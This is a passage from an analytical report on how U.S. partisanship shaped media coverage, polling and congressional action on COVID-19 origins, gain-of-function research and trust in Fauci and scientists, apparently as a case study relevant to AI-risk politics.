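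Cable news channels, which Hart and colleagues left out, differed in how often they mentioned partisans and health officials. Good Authority's *How did U.S. television news networks cover the pandemic?* reported that 11 percent of transcript paragraphs on both Fox News and MSNBC mentioned partisan figures or groups, while 8 percent mentioned health agencies or officials. CNN and the broadcast networks mentioned health officials more often than partisans.

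### Later studies of the origin question

*Pandemic Culture Wars* (Rao, Guo and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 270 million tweets about COVID-19 posted by 2.1 million U.S. users between January 2020 and November 2021. It estimated each user's ideology from the news sites they shared and the language of their tweets. Liberals wrote 5.1 tweets for every one by a conservative overall, but only 2.1 on the origin of the virus, the lowest ratio of the five issues studied. Relative to liberals, conservatives were therefore about 2.4 times as prominent in discussion of the origin as in the whole sample.

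This measures attention, not belief, and the origin category was the least reliable of the five. When Rao and colleagues checked their sorting against human judgments, the origin category scored 0.51, where 1 is perfect, while the other issues scored between 0.74 and 0.92. They also took some of the search terms from a Wikipedia article on *Plandemic*, a conspiracy film, which may have drawn in more conspiratorial tweets.

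*Cascaded Semantic Fractionation for identifying a domain in social media* (Danowski, Riopelle and Yan, 2024) examined 95,215 public Facebook posts about the Wuhan laboratory and found that the content of the claim changed over time. "Biological" and "warfare" appeared together 2,234 times in the first burst of posts, in late January 2020, but only four times in the last, on February 9 and 10, 2021. Danowski and colleagues interpret this as a conspiracy theory turning into a plausible hypothesis about an accident. But the last burst began the day after Facebook started removing claims that the virus was man-made, so Facebook may have deleted some posts that would have contradicted this interpretation. The WHO team was also announcing its findings from Wuhan at the time, and those dominated the posts.

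The same study found that Fox News gave the subject nearly twice as much airtime as CNN and almost three times as much as MSNBC. Fox's coverage was only loosely correlated with the number of Facebook posts on the same day (0.33). Either could have influenced the other, or both could have followed the same events. The GDELT Project's *How Has Television News Covered The Covid-19 Lab Leak Theory?* shows that coverage across the three channels rose sharply only in 2021.

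Factors other than party politics also slanted coverage. *Telling stories about the origins of the Covid-19 pandemic* (Walker, 2021) compared how newspapers in Australia, Britain, China and the United States covered the WHO mission. Western coverage ranged from neutral to skeptical until a contested report that China had withheld data, then became overwhelmingly negative toward China. Walker found that partisanship was associated with newspapers' owners, and that papers also repeated one another uncritically.

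### Who politicized it?

Many on the left blamed right-wing media and politicians for promoting a fringe idea. Salon's *The media is being duped by Republicans on the lab leak theory* (2021) argued that the press had given in to bullying, and that headlines about a leak lent credibility to the bioweapon story that Trump and his allies had hinted at. A second Salon article (2021) argued that journalists had been right to dismiss the hypothesis early on, because nobody had produced evidence for it. It played down the Wall Street Journal's report as a story about three people who saw a doctor with flu-like symptoms during flu season.

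Conservatives accused scientists and the press of rejecting a plausible hypothesis because of who had voiced it. The Heritage Foundation's *With Trump Out of White House, Media Suddenly Finds “Lab Leak Theory” Plausible* makes the charge in its title. Members of Congress made the same charge in a letter to Facebook, released by the Office of Rep. Weber (2021), and Cotton said that reporters had rejected the theory because "I was the one saying it." Some mainstream journalists partly agreed. Maggie Haberman of the New York Times said that people had not taken the theory seriously because the Trump administration lacked credibility. Kennedy (2021), in *An argument for why the lab-leak theory of COVID’s origin remains unlikely*, blamed Trump's record of falsehoods and anti-Chinese racism, but also "botched reporting" of what Cotton had said.

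The order of events counts against the simplest version of each account. The Post called the theory "debunked" before the Lancet letter appeared and more than two months before Trump endorsed the theory, so neither the letter nor his endorsement can explain that headline. Trump left office in January 2021, but Facebook tightened its rules the next month and coverage did not surge until May. That four-month delay suggests the press was not just waiting for him to leave. Fox did promote the theory early, but the Post acknowledged in its own correction that nobody had ever disproved it.

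Confusion between different claims explains some of the coverage that Trump's presence does not. *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy on the Origins*, a 2021 journal editorial, says that scientists in 2020 associated a laboratory origin mainly with a deliberately engineered virus, and became more open to it once people distinguished accidental escape from deliberate engineering. Cotton had drawn the same distinction in February 2020, but only after the first headlines had appeared.

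## What polls show about pandemic origins and gain-of-function research

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to suspect that the new coronavirus came from a laboratory even before President Trump endorsed the idea. In mid-March 2020, Pew Research Center asked Americans how the virus had most likely come about. Forty-three percent said naturally and 29 percent said in a laboratory, and most of those who chose a laboratory thought someone had developed it on purpose. The party figures in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab* show that a laboratory was the choice of 38 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats when the responses are added up, a gap of 17 points.

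Trump endorsed the theory at the end of April. In May, according to YouGov (2021), 72 percent of Republicans and 33 percent of Democrats thought the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, a gap of 39 points. As a party cue, his endorsement could have widened the gap, but the two pollsters also asked different questions. Pew had people choose the most likely explanation, while YouGov asked whether a laboratory origin was true and counted both "definitely" and "probably" as agreement. Some of the 22-point difference between the polls is probably due to wording, but we can't tell from these polls how much.

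### Belief in a laboratory origin since 2020

Three pollsters have asked more than once whether the coronavirus came from a laboratory. In polls for The Economist, YouGov asks whether it is true that the virus originated in a laboratory in China. Fox News asked in 2021 whether the virus was created by scientists and leaked from a Chinese laboratory, or started naturally. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm run the Fox News polls together. Morning Consult's *Record-High Share of Americans Believe the Coronavirus Leaked From Chinese Lab* compares two surveys, a week apart, on whether the virus "spilled" from a laboratory or moved naturally from animals. YouGov's later figures come from YouGov (2023) and Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*, and the later Fox News figures come from Fox News (2023).

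| Pollster | Date of poll | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | May 2020 | 72 | 33 | +39 |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1, 2021 | 77 | 43 | +34 |
| YouGov | March 4–7, 2023 | 85 | 53 | +32 |
| YouGov, in Mahoning Matters | May 23–26, 2025 | 81 | 40 | +41 |
| Fox News | June 2021 | 79 | 41 | +38 |
| Fox News | March 24–27, 2023 | 82 | 41 | +41 |
| Morning Consult | February 24–26, 2023 | 67 | 32 | +35 |
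| Morning Consult | March 3–5, 2023 | 72 | 42 | +30 |
| Morning Consult | About a month later | 62 | 37 | +25 |

The partisan gap was wide by May 2020 and has stayed wide without clearly growing. It is usually a little smaller than the average party difference on political values, which Pew put at 39 points in 2019. The May 2020 starting point is less certain than the rest because YouGov's articles give two national totals for that month, 49 and 54 percent.

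The partisan gap in YouGov's polls rose from 32 points in 2023 to 41 in 2025, but the increase may be due to chance. Each poll included roughly 500 people from each party, so the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 9 points before weighting, which increases it. The fall among Democrats, from 53 to 40 percent, is less likely to be chance, because the margin of error on that change is only about 6 points before weighting.

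Part of the explanation may be that Democrats' belief in a lab leak was at a high point when the 2023 poll was taken. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that the Energy Department favored a leak. In Morning Consult's surveys, belief in a leak rose within about a week by 10 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. A month later, both parties had moved back toward a natural origin, Republicans by more. News shifted opinion quickly in both parties but left most of the gap between them in place.

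People who say the virus came from a laboratory also hold several distinct beliefs. In YouGov's 2021 poll, 39 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats said someone had created the virus in a laboratory and released it on purpose. Only 12 percent of all adults thought a natural virus had escaped by accident while scientists were studying it. By March 2023, two-thirds of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats believed the release was deliberate, a theory U.S. intelligence agencies had not endorsed. The distinction matters for policy because someone who thinks China released the virus on purpose may become warier of China without becoming more concerned about laboratory safety.

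### A gap of 7 points or 38?

In late June 2021, Politico and Harvard polled 1,009 adults and found that 59 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats thought the virus had leaked from a laboratory, a gap of 7 points. A Fox News poll the same month found a gap of 38 points. *Poll Finds Majority of Democrats Believe Wuhan Coronavirus Came From Wuhan Laboratory* (2021), an article on the conservative site Townhall, quotes Politico as saying that most people in both parties now accepted the belief.

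Robert Blendon, the Harvard professor who designed the poll, was surprised too. He told Politico that his polls usually show a big split between the parties. He suggested that President Biden's order for an intelligence review had signaled to Democrats "that there might be something there."

Biden's order can explain only part of the difference. The partisan gaps in the two polls differ by 31 points because Democrats were 11 points more likely to choose a laboratory in the Politico-Harvard poll than in the Fox News poll, while Republicans were 20 points less likely to. The order might have persuaded Democrats, but it gave Republicans no reason to become more doubtful of a laboratory origin.

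The questions differed in several ways. Gigafact's *Do recent polls find that more Americans have come to believe* (2021) collects some of the wording.

| Pollster | Laboratory answer | Main alternative | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico-Harvard, in the Washington Examiner | A laboratory leak in China | Contact with an infected animal | +7 (June 2021) |
| Fox News | Created by scientists and leaked from a lab in China | Started naturally | +38 (June 2021) |
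| YouGov | Originated in a lab in China | Answering that this is false | +34 (May–June 2021) |
| Morning Consult | Spilled from a virology lab in China | Moved naturally from animals to humans | +35 (February 2023) |

Fox News's phrase "created by scientists" could have put off Democrats who suspected that an unaltered virus had escaped, but YouGov and Morning Consult found partisan gaps nearly as large without using the phrase. Morning Consult's figure is from 2023, though its *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again* says that the national share believing in a leak had been roughly steady since June 2021.

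People without an opinion affect the overall share of Americans who believe in a lab leak, but they do not explain the partisan gap. In March 2023, Quinnipiac University (2023) found that 64 percent of Americans thought a leak more likely, while Morning Consult, where 31 percent had no opinion, found 51 percent. In Morning Consult's early March survey, 72 percent of Republicans chose a leak and 8 percent chose animals, compared with 42 percent and 28 percent of Democrats. Among only those who chose one of the two, 90 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats chose a leak, so the gap is still 30 points.

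Sampling error is also too small to explain the difference between the two polls. If about 300 respondents in the Politico-Harvard poll belonged to each party, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be around 8 points, or perhaps 10 after weighting. The true gap would then be at most 17 points, half of what YouGov found a few weeks earlier.

The word "leak" may be a better explanation, at least for Republicans. It suggests an accident, but many Republicans believed that someone had released the virus on purpose. Those respondents had no natural answer if the choice was between a leak and an infected animal, and about a fifth of the Politico-Harvard sample chose neither. This is a guess, because Fox News also used the word "leaked" and 79 percent of Republicans still agreed. Only an experiment that gave each wording to a random half of the same sample could settle it. Until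 then, the Politico-Harvard result is an outlier and weak evidence that the parties ever agreed about the origin.

### Support for the research itself

Opinion on gain-of-function research was less divided by party than opinion on the pandemic's origin. Schulte, in *Poll*, reported a Hill-HarrisX survey of 950 registered voters on June 29 and 30, 2021. Voters were asked whether medical research should continue to work with viruses in search of cures, even if it might create deadlier mutations, or stop, even if vaccines and cures came more slowly. Majorities in both parties wanted it to continue, with 77 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans in favor, a 19-point gap.

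Three weeks earlier, Rasmussen Reports had asked likely voters a blunter question: "Should the U.S. government be funding gain-of-function virus research?" The question, published in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2021), did not define the term or mention cures. Rasmussen Reports' *Only 40% of Voters Think Dr. Fauci Told the Truth* (2021) reports that 52 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans said yes, a gap of −28 points. Among all voters, 35 percent were not sure, 34 percent said yes and 31 percent said no.

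The Hill-HarrisX results included no undecided respondents, so excluding them from Rasmussen's results makes the comparison fairer. Rasmussen's figure for support then becomes 76 percent among Democrats, almost the same as in the Hill-HarrisX poll, and 35 percent among Republicans, 23 points lower than in that poll. The difference between the questions seems to have mattered mostly to Republicans. They may have objected more to the government paying for the research than to the research itself, or the mention of cures may have won them over.

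Later polling on science in general partly fits the first explanation. In October 2025, 76 percent of Republicans and 93 percent of Democrats told Pew that government investment in scientific research was worthwhile. But Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* reports that 54 percent of Republicans also thought private investment would produce enough progress without it, a view few Democrats shared. A Republican could therefore oppose federal funding for virus experiments because they think it unnecessary, even if they are not unusually afraid of viruses.

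### Fauci and a term few people know

The largest partisan gap in Rasmussen's 2021 poll was over whether Anthony Fauci had told the truth about government funding for gain-of-function research. Sixty-six percent of Republicans and 23 percent of Democrats said he had not, a gap of 43 points. The gap over whether the government should fund the research at all was 15 points narrower.

Polling by KFF, a health research organization, found that in April 2020 about 8 in 10 Americans trusted Fauci to provide reliable information, with similar shares in both parties. Within two years, only a quarter of Republicans still trusted him, compared with about half of all Americans, according to the Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *The Evolving Perceptions of Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2026). This was the largest change in these polls, and views from before the pandemic cannot explain it, because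 the parties started out in agreement.

Rasmussen returned to the subject in May 2026 with a question that quoted Fauci's own definition of gain-of-function research, then asked whether he had told the truth about funding it. According to Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up* (2026), 56 percent of Republicans and 26 percent of Democrats said he had not. The gap between the parties had fallen from 43 to 30 points, slightly more than simple sampling error would produce, but the added definition makes the two polls hard to compare.

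In the same poll, 15 percent of likely voters said they were very familiar with the research and 23 percent said they were somewhat familiar, while 55 percent were not familiar with it. Half of Republicans claimed some familiarity, compared with 30 percent of Democrats, but similar shares said they were very familiar, at 18 and 15 percent.

Rasmussen Reports' *Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the Fauci question by familiarity. Among people who said they were not at all familiar with gain-of-function research, 30 percent thought Fauci had told the truth about funding it and 35 percent thought he had not. Nearly two-thirds of this group therefore had an opinion, although the one-sentence definition they had just read could not have told them what the government had funded. Their answers are better evidence of their opinion of Fauci than of their views on virus research.

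Rasmussen leans conservative, and its slant shows more in its questions and write-ups than in its sample, which was 35 percent Democratic and 33 percent Republican in May 2026. The write-up states as fact that taxpayers had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan, although Fauci and his critics disagree about whether the work there qualified as gain-of-function. Rasmussen also asks about conspiracies more than most pollsters do. In Rasmussen Reports' *Many Suspect COVID-19 Outbreak Was Not Accidental* (2026), 59 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that the pandemic was part of a secret plan by global elites to reduce the world's population. Since a third of Democrats said this, some people are probably expressing a general suspicion or agreeing with whatever the pollster puts to them.

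That makes another result from May 2026 hard to interpret. Seventy-eight percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats suspected some U.S. officials of helping to cover up China's role. This may show that distrust crosses party lines, but it may also show that wording such as "some officials" and "somewhat likely" is easy to agree with.

That summer, Fauci invoked his right against self-incrimination at a Senate hearing on July 29. Confidence that he had given trustworthy health information fell from 55 percent in April to 50 percent in August, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *46% Want Contempt Charges Against Dr. Fauci* found that 41 percent opposed prosecuting him. Neither result shows how much opinion changed within each party. Annenberg's first surveys about Fauci, in 2021, asked about his advice on COVID-19 and found confidence of between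 63 and 71 percent. The decline therefore continued long after he left government at the end of 2022.

### Trust in scientists

Distrust of one official could have spread to scientists in general, and the parties have moved apart in how much they trust scientists. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* reports that in October 2025, 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, a 25-point gap. The Republican share had dropped 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and then leveled off. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found a similar fall among Republicans, from 82 percent in January 2019 to 56 percent in May 2023.

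Democrats had more confidence in scientists than Republicans did even before the pandemic, though the dispute over the virus's origin may have added to the difference. In a 2019 Pew survey, 43 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of Republicans had "a great deal" of confidence in scientists, according to SouthGATV's *Whether you trust scientists may depend on your political party, survey says*.

*Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024) traces the division further back using the General Social Survey, which has asked about confidence in the scientific community since the 1970s. It estimates the chance that liberals and conservatives had a great deal of confidence, adjusting for differences such as age and education. The groups began to separate in the 1990s. By 2016 the estimates were 52 percent for liberals and 37 percent for conservatives,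 and by 2022 they were 60 and 30 percent. Half of the 30-point gap in 2022 therefore already existed in 2016, before the COVID-19 pandemic.

Since 2016, confidence in science has risen by 8 points among liberals and fallen by 7 among conservatives, so liberals account for slightly more than half of the increase in the gap. Liberals' confidence was even higher in 2021, at 72 percent. A suspicion that scientists had caused a pandemic and concealed it might explain why conservatives lost confidence, but not why liberals gained it.

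The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the origin dispute lowered Republican confidence in scientists. That confidence fell during the same months as the fights over lockdowns, masks and vaccines. It then held steady after 2021, even though the origin dispute returned to the front pages in 2023 and the White House declared a leak the true origin in 2025. If the dispute had been the main cause, confidence should have kept falling. Believing in a leak also evidently did not require distrusting scientists. The share of Democrats who believed in a laboratory origin rose by 20 points between May 2020 and March 2023 in YouGov's polls, yet Democrats' confidence in scientists stayed high.

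Between 2020 and 2023, confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew asked about, which also included the military and business leaders. *The surprising truth about trust in science* likewise treats the decline in trust in science as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions. Milkoreit and Smith consider pandemic policy, Trump's attacks on scientific agencies, and disputes over evolution and transgender rights as possible causes, and conclude that no existing theory fully explains the change.

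### Which kinds of division occurred

Two of the five kinds of division clearly occurred. The parties came to disagree about where the virus originated, and the gap in their trust in Fauci and in scientists grew much wider. Trust is the better example of an issue becoming partisan, because polls showed the parties close together in early 2020 and far apart two years later, whereas the gap on the virus's origin was already wide when YouGov first asked about it.

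On some questions of trust, the parties were close. In May 2025, 60 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats had little or no trust in what the U.S. government said about the origin of the virus. Republicans' distrust persisted even though the administration's account by then matched what most of them already believed.

The parties also differed on policy, but by less, and the size of the gap depended on whether the question was about finding cures or spending federal money. Both polls date from June 2021, so they cannot show whether the parties differed before the pandemic or have moved since. None of these polls measured concern about a future laboratory accident, which would be the closest equivalent to concern about AI risk.

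There is little sign of a lasting difference between the parties in how important they considered the issue. In a 2021 Politico-Harvard poll, almost two-thirds of Republicans and of Democrats said that investigating the virus's origin was extremely or very important. By March 2023, voters in a Fox News poll were less worried about the pandemic than about any of the other 13 issues listed.

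## Gain-of-function research in Congress since 2021

Members of Congress have fought over blame for the pandemic more than over rules for virus research. Republicans wrote most of the bills on the research, and their hearings with Anthony Fauci were hostile. But when one of those bills came to a vote, most Democrats supported it or let it pass.

### Letters and bills without Democrats

In March 2021, three Republicans who helped lead a House health subcommittee wrote to NIH asking for details of its support for coronavirus research in Wuhan. One of them, Morgan Griffith, had criticized laboratory oversight alongside Democrats in 2017. No Democrat signed the letter or the requests that followed it, Undark reported.

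Early bills had the same one-sided support. In October 2021, Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas proposed a moratorium on research that gives enhanced properties to influenza viruses and coronaviruses, and all ten of his cosponsors were fellow Republicans. A Senate bill asking the Government Accountability Office to audit NIH's funding of such research also had only Republican cosponsors. The lack of Democratic cosponsors is more surprising for this bill, because in 2017 members of both parties had used an audit by the same office to criticize federal laboratories. Both bills fall far short of Harbridge's 20 percent threshold for bipartisanship.

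Some Democrats wanted to know where the virus came from. Anna Eshoo of California, who chaired the House subcommittee, said in May 2021 that "we must consider every hypothesis available" and called for independent scientists to investigate. But Democrats, who controlled both chambers, were reluctant to open their own investigation or subpoena NIH officials. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A House committee set out to investigate COVID. Surprisingly, it’s making headway*, Democrats called the Republican inquiries a "witch hunt."

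The Senate hearings of 2021 help explain their reluctance. On May 11, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, accused Fauci of allowing scientists to create "superviruses." Fauci answered that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan institute. On July 20, Paul suggested that Fauci had lied to Congress, which is a crime, and accused him of trying to obscure responsibility for four million deaths.

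Paul and Fauci were partly arguing about a definition. EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan had used grant money from Fauci's institute to insert small pieces of newly discovered bat coronaviruses into a well-studied one. The institute said the work fell outside the 2014 funding pause because it had not expected the hybrids to be more dangerous to people. Richard Ebright, the longtime critic of such experiments, said it was "unequivocally" gain-of-function research. The Intercept's *Rand Paul’s Attack on Anthony Fauci Chills Scientific Debate Over Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) mostly took Fauci's side, but an update that September said new documents strengthened his critics' case on the definition. The scientists the Intercept consulted still agreed unanimously that the experiment in those documents could not have directly started the pandemic. Paul therefore had a reasonable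 argument for calling the research gain-of-function, but a very weak one for blaming it for the pandemic's deaths.

After the July hearing, several scientists who opposed gain-of-function experiments would not speak to the Intercept on the record. They said partisans would vilify them for anything they said about Wuhan. The article came out about a week after the hearing, so it can't show that they stayed silent for long. Ebright and other critics spoke openly to Undark the following year.

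### Bills that nobody opposed

Two weeks after Paul and Fauci first clashed, the Senate approved three measures in four days without a recorded dissent. On May 25, 2021, it adopted Paul's amendment permanently banning U.S. funding of gain-of-function research in China. The amendment's five named cosponsors were all Republicans (Office of Senator Rand Paul, 2021), but senators approved it by voice vote and the chamber broke into cheers. The next day the Senate passed a bill to declassify intelligence on possible links between the Wuhan institute and the virus. On May 28 it called for a full World Health Organization investigation (The Lobby News, *S.Res. 256*).

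The Senate does not record names when it passes a measure by voice vote or unanimous consent, so a party difference cannot be calculated for these votes. A single Democrat could have objected to the second and third measures, but none did.

The funding ban and the declassification bill then stalled. The ban was part of a large bill on economic competition with China, and negotiators left it out of the final version in July 2022. When Paul tried to restore it, Democrats objected, according to the Office of Senator Rand Paul (2022). They may have turned against the ban, or they may not have wanted to reopen an almost finished bill.

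The House, where Democrats had the majority, never voted on the declassification bill. Trunsky (2021), in *Pelosi's Office Silent on Action to Determine Origins of COVID-19*, reported that Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office would not say whether the House ever would. House leaders initially had a reason to wait, because President Biden had ordered his own intelligence review on the day the Senate passed the bill. But the House still did not act after that review finished in August 2021.

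Republicans won the House in November 2022, while Democrats kept the Senate. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a new version, the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023, with four original cosponsors, all Republicans. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on March 1. The House passed it 419 to 0 on March 10, according to News From The States' *Congress unanimously votes to require declassified information on COVID-19 origins*, and Biden signed it on March 20.

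House Democrats did not act on one version of the bill for a year and a half, but none of them voted against the next version. Shortly before that vote, the Energy Department's view that a leak was more likely had become public. The House also had new leaders, who decided which bills came to the floor.

The House debate in Congressional Record's *COVID–19 Origin Act of 2023* (2023) shows that members disagreed about the virus's origin even though they voted unanimously for the bill. Mike Turner, the Ohio Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said that classified information made a laboratory leak close to likely. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the committee's senior Democrat, said that he and Turner had both seen all of that information and "we don't know." Himes complained that people's beliefs about the virus's origin had come to indicate their politics, then urged everyone to vote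 for the bill. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, said that whether scientists should do gain-of-function research at all was "a legitimate question."

The bill was easy to support. Even someone who favored a natural origin could accept its wording, which was only that there was "reason to believe" the pandemic "may have originated" at the Wuhan institute. The bill also released information without placing any new rules on laboratories, so the vote is weak evidence of whether the parties agreed on how to regulate them.

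### The turn against EcoHealth Alliance

In January 2023, House Republicans created a select subcommittee to investigate the pandemic. Its Republican and Democratic members published different conclusions about where the virus came from in December 2024, but they agreed about some of the people they investigated.

Staff and members from both parties attended more than 100 hours of interviews together, including a long one with Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president. At a hearing on May 1, 2024, Democrats and Republicans both questioned him harshly. Within three weeks, the Biden administration suspended federal funding for Daszak and EcoHealth and proposed barring them from receiving more. The health department said that EcoHealth had failed to tell NIH when viruses under study in Wuhan appeared to grow beyond permitted limits. NIH had known about that lapse since October 2021, and the department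 did not explain why it acted only in May 2024. Pressure from both parties in Congress is a plausible reason, since the subcommittee had recommended the suspension.

Daszak said the subcommittee had treated him unfairly and pointed out that its Republican majority had called for the funding ban before hearing his testimony.

On May 22 the subcommittee questioned David Morens, a longtime adviser to Fauci. Morens had written to colleagues that he had learned "how to make emails disappear" after someone requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. Raul Ruiz of California, the senior Democrat, told him, "It is not antiscience to hold you accountable." In August 2026, Morens pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States (Etzel 2026, *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy*).

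The agreement had limits. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, thought these two inquiries were valuable but would not have given the subcommittee's overall work an A. Democrats described Daszak and Morens as isolated wrongdoers and stressed that nobody had shown that U.S.-funded research caused the pandemic. Republicans thought the problem was how NIH reviewed and supervised grants. This difference matters for policy because punishing two people does not require a new oversight system.

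Congress also cut off other sources of money. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, added a ban on Pentagon funding for EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute to a defense bill that the Senate passed. Senators had many other reasons to vote for a defense bill, so its passage is weak evidence of support for the ban. Ernst later said that the Senate Armed Services Committee had unanimously adopted another amendment against EcoHealth, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Senate Republican Secures Potential Knockout Blow Against EcoHealth Alliance*. That is better evidence because the committee considered her amendment by itself.

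### The proposed review board

The Risky Research Review Act is the most direct test of whether the parties can agree on rules. Paul introduced it in July 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and negotiated revisions with Gary Peters of Michigan, the Democratic chair of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The committee approved it 8 to 1 that September, according to *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*, an article by the AAMC, an association of medical schools.

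The Act would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board, an independent agency of scientists from outside government with expertise in biology, biosafety and national security. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers applying for federal money would have to disclose whether their project might be high-risk, a category that includes gain-of-function research.
2. The funding agency would have to certify the proposals it received.
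3. The board would weigh the threat to public health, safety and national security, and could ask for more information or recommend extra precautions.
4. The agency could not fund a high-risk project without the board's approval.

The board could also pause research already under way. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their funding or be barred from receiving more, and agency employees could face discipline. The legislation-tracking site BillTrack50 puts the budget at $30 million a year from 2026 to 2035, or $300 million in total.

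The main change from the 2017 policy, which left the final decision to the funding agency, is that the board's decision would be binding.

The Act would still not cover private research, because the board's power comes from control over federal grants. Rocco Casagrande, whose firm Gryphon Scientific had assessed the risks of gain-of-function research for the government, told Undark that he could legally experiment on some dangerous flu strains in his garage with his own money.

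Paul, by then chairman, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. Griffith introduced a companion bill in the House, citing NIH's handling of EcoHealth as proof that the agency could not review risky research properly. The Senate bill had one cosponsor, a Democrat, according to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*. The bill therefore passes Harbridge's test, although one cosponsor is little evidence of support in either party.

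The committee approved it on July 30, 2025, by 11 votes to 2. The clerk's record, Kilbride (2025), in *Business Meeting on July 30, 2025*, lists all eight Republicans in favor. Three Democrats who were present voted yes (Peters, Maggie Hassan and John Fetterman) and two voted no (Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin). That makes the calculation simple:

party difference = | 100% − 60% | = 40 points

Two absent Democrats registered positions by proxy, Richard Blumenthal in favor and Andy Kim against, but the official count excludes them. With the proxies included, four of seven Democrats (57 percent) supported the bill, and the gap between the parties rises to 43 points. AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* named Gallego and Kim as the two no votes, but the committee's own record is the better source.

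A difference of 40 points is modest for Congress. The vote would not count as a party-line vote under Roll Call's definition, because most Democrats voted with most Republicans. But one more Democratic no vote would have raised the difference to 60 points. Of the 15 bills the committee voted on that day, this was the only one that anyone opposed.

### Why the board has had no floor vote

The committee voted on the 2024 bill in September, but Peters did not formally report it to the full Senate until December 5, according to Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act*. That left too little time to pass the bill before that Congress ended weeks later.

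The 2025 bill stalled even though the Senate had time to act on it. Paul reported it to the Senate on September 17, 2025, and PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* showed it still on the calendar in June 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Democratic opposition doesn't fully explain this either. Republicans have controlled the Senate since January 2025, so their leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans hold 53 seats. If all of them backed the Act, it would still need seven Democratic votes, and four Democrats on the committee already supported it. Democrats might still have blocked it, but Republican leaders never brought it to the floor.

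One possible reason is that President Trump's May 2025 executive order on dangerous biological research made a law seem less urgent. But the committee voted for the bill almost three months later, so at least some members of both parties still thought a law was worth having. The bill may simply have been a low priority, like most bills that clear a committee.

### Fauci and the contempt vote

The committee divided completely over Fauci a year after it approved the review board. At a hearing on July 29, 2026, Fauci invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination more than 100 times. Paul had police escort Fauci's lawyer out of the room.

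Paul argued that Fauci had no right to stay silent because Biden's pardon, which covered any federal offenses between 2014 and January 2025, had removed the risk of prosecution. The pardon did not cover state charges or any false statement Fauci might make at the new hearing. According to the Associated Press' *Senate committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt* (2026), Hassan said that Republicans were waiting for a misstatement so that they could prosecute him for it.

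On August 6 the committee voted 8 to 5 to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. Every Republican who voted was in favor and every Democrat was against. Before the vote, Democrats offered five motions to delay it, according to Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026). Blumenthal said that lawyers could speak even at Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist hearings in the 1950s. Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, answered criticism of the process by saying that the country had still had no "reckoning" over the pandemic.

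Peters, Hassan and Blumenthal had supported Paul's review board in 2025, but all three now spoke against him on Fauci. They argued about witnesses' rights and fair procedure, not the safety of virus experiments, so they could still agree with him about research.

Three weeks later, however, Trump administration officials were holding up the prosecution because they had doubts about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Raw Story's *Trump officials secretly stall Fauci prosecution over fatal flaw* (2026).

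| Measure | Cosponsors from the other party | Vote | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on enhancing flu viruses and coronaviruses, 2021 | 0 of 10 | None | None |
| Ban on funding gain-of-function research in China, 2021 | 0 of 5 | Senate voice vote | Not recorded |
| COVID-19 Origin Act, 2023 | 0 of 4 at introduction | House, 419–0 | 0 points |
| Risky Research Review Act, 2025 | 1 of 1 | Senate committee, 11–2 | 40 points |
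| Contempt resolution against Fauci, 2026 | Not applicable | Senate committee, 8–5 | 100 points |

Sponsorship was a poor guide to how members would vote. Two measures with no Democratic cosponsors passed a chamber without opposition. Many Democrats seem to have been unwilling to cosponsor a Republican bill about the pandemic but also unwilling to vote against it. The votes may also understate partisan disagreement, because leaders seldom schedule votes on bills that only one party likes. The moratorium, which would have restricted research the most, never got a vote, so it is unclear how much restriction Democrats would have supported.

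### Obstacle or opportunity?

Some biosecurity experts think partisanship made reform harder. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University told Undark in 2022 that "hyper-partisan polarization" could prevent public concern from producing good policy. Laura Kahn, a physician who had studied biosafety at Princeton, was distressed that one party was leading the search for the truth on an issue she thought should have been bipartisan. Ebright said he found strong interest in reform among Republicans and "strong opposition" among Democratic leaders in Congress.

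Some evidence supports this view. House Democrats did nothing with a declassification bill that their own members later supported unanimously. In February 2022, the Kansas Senate narrowly passed a bill requiring a new federal laboratory to publish a list of its accidents, and every yes vote came from a Republican. Before the pandemic, members of both parties in Congress had seemed to want this kind of oversight.

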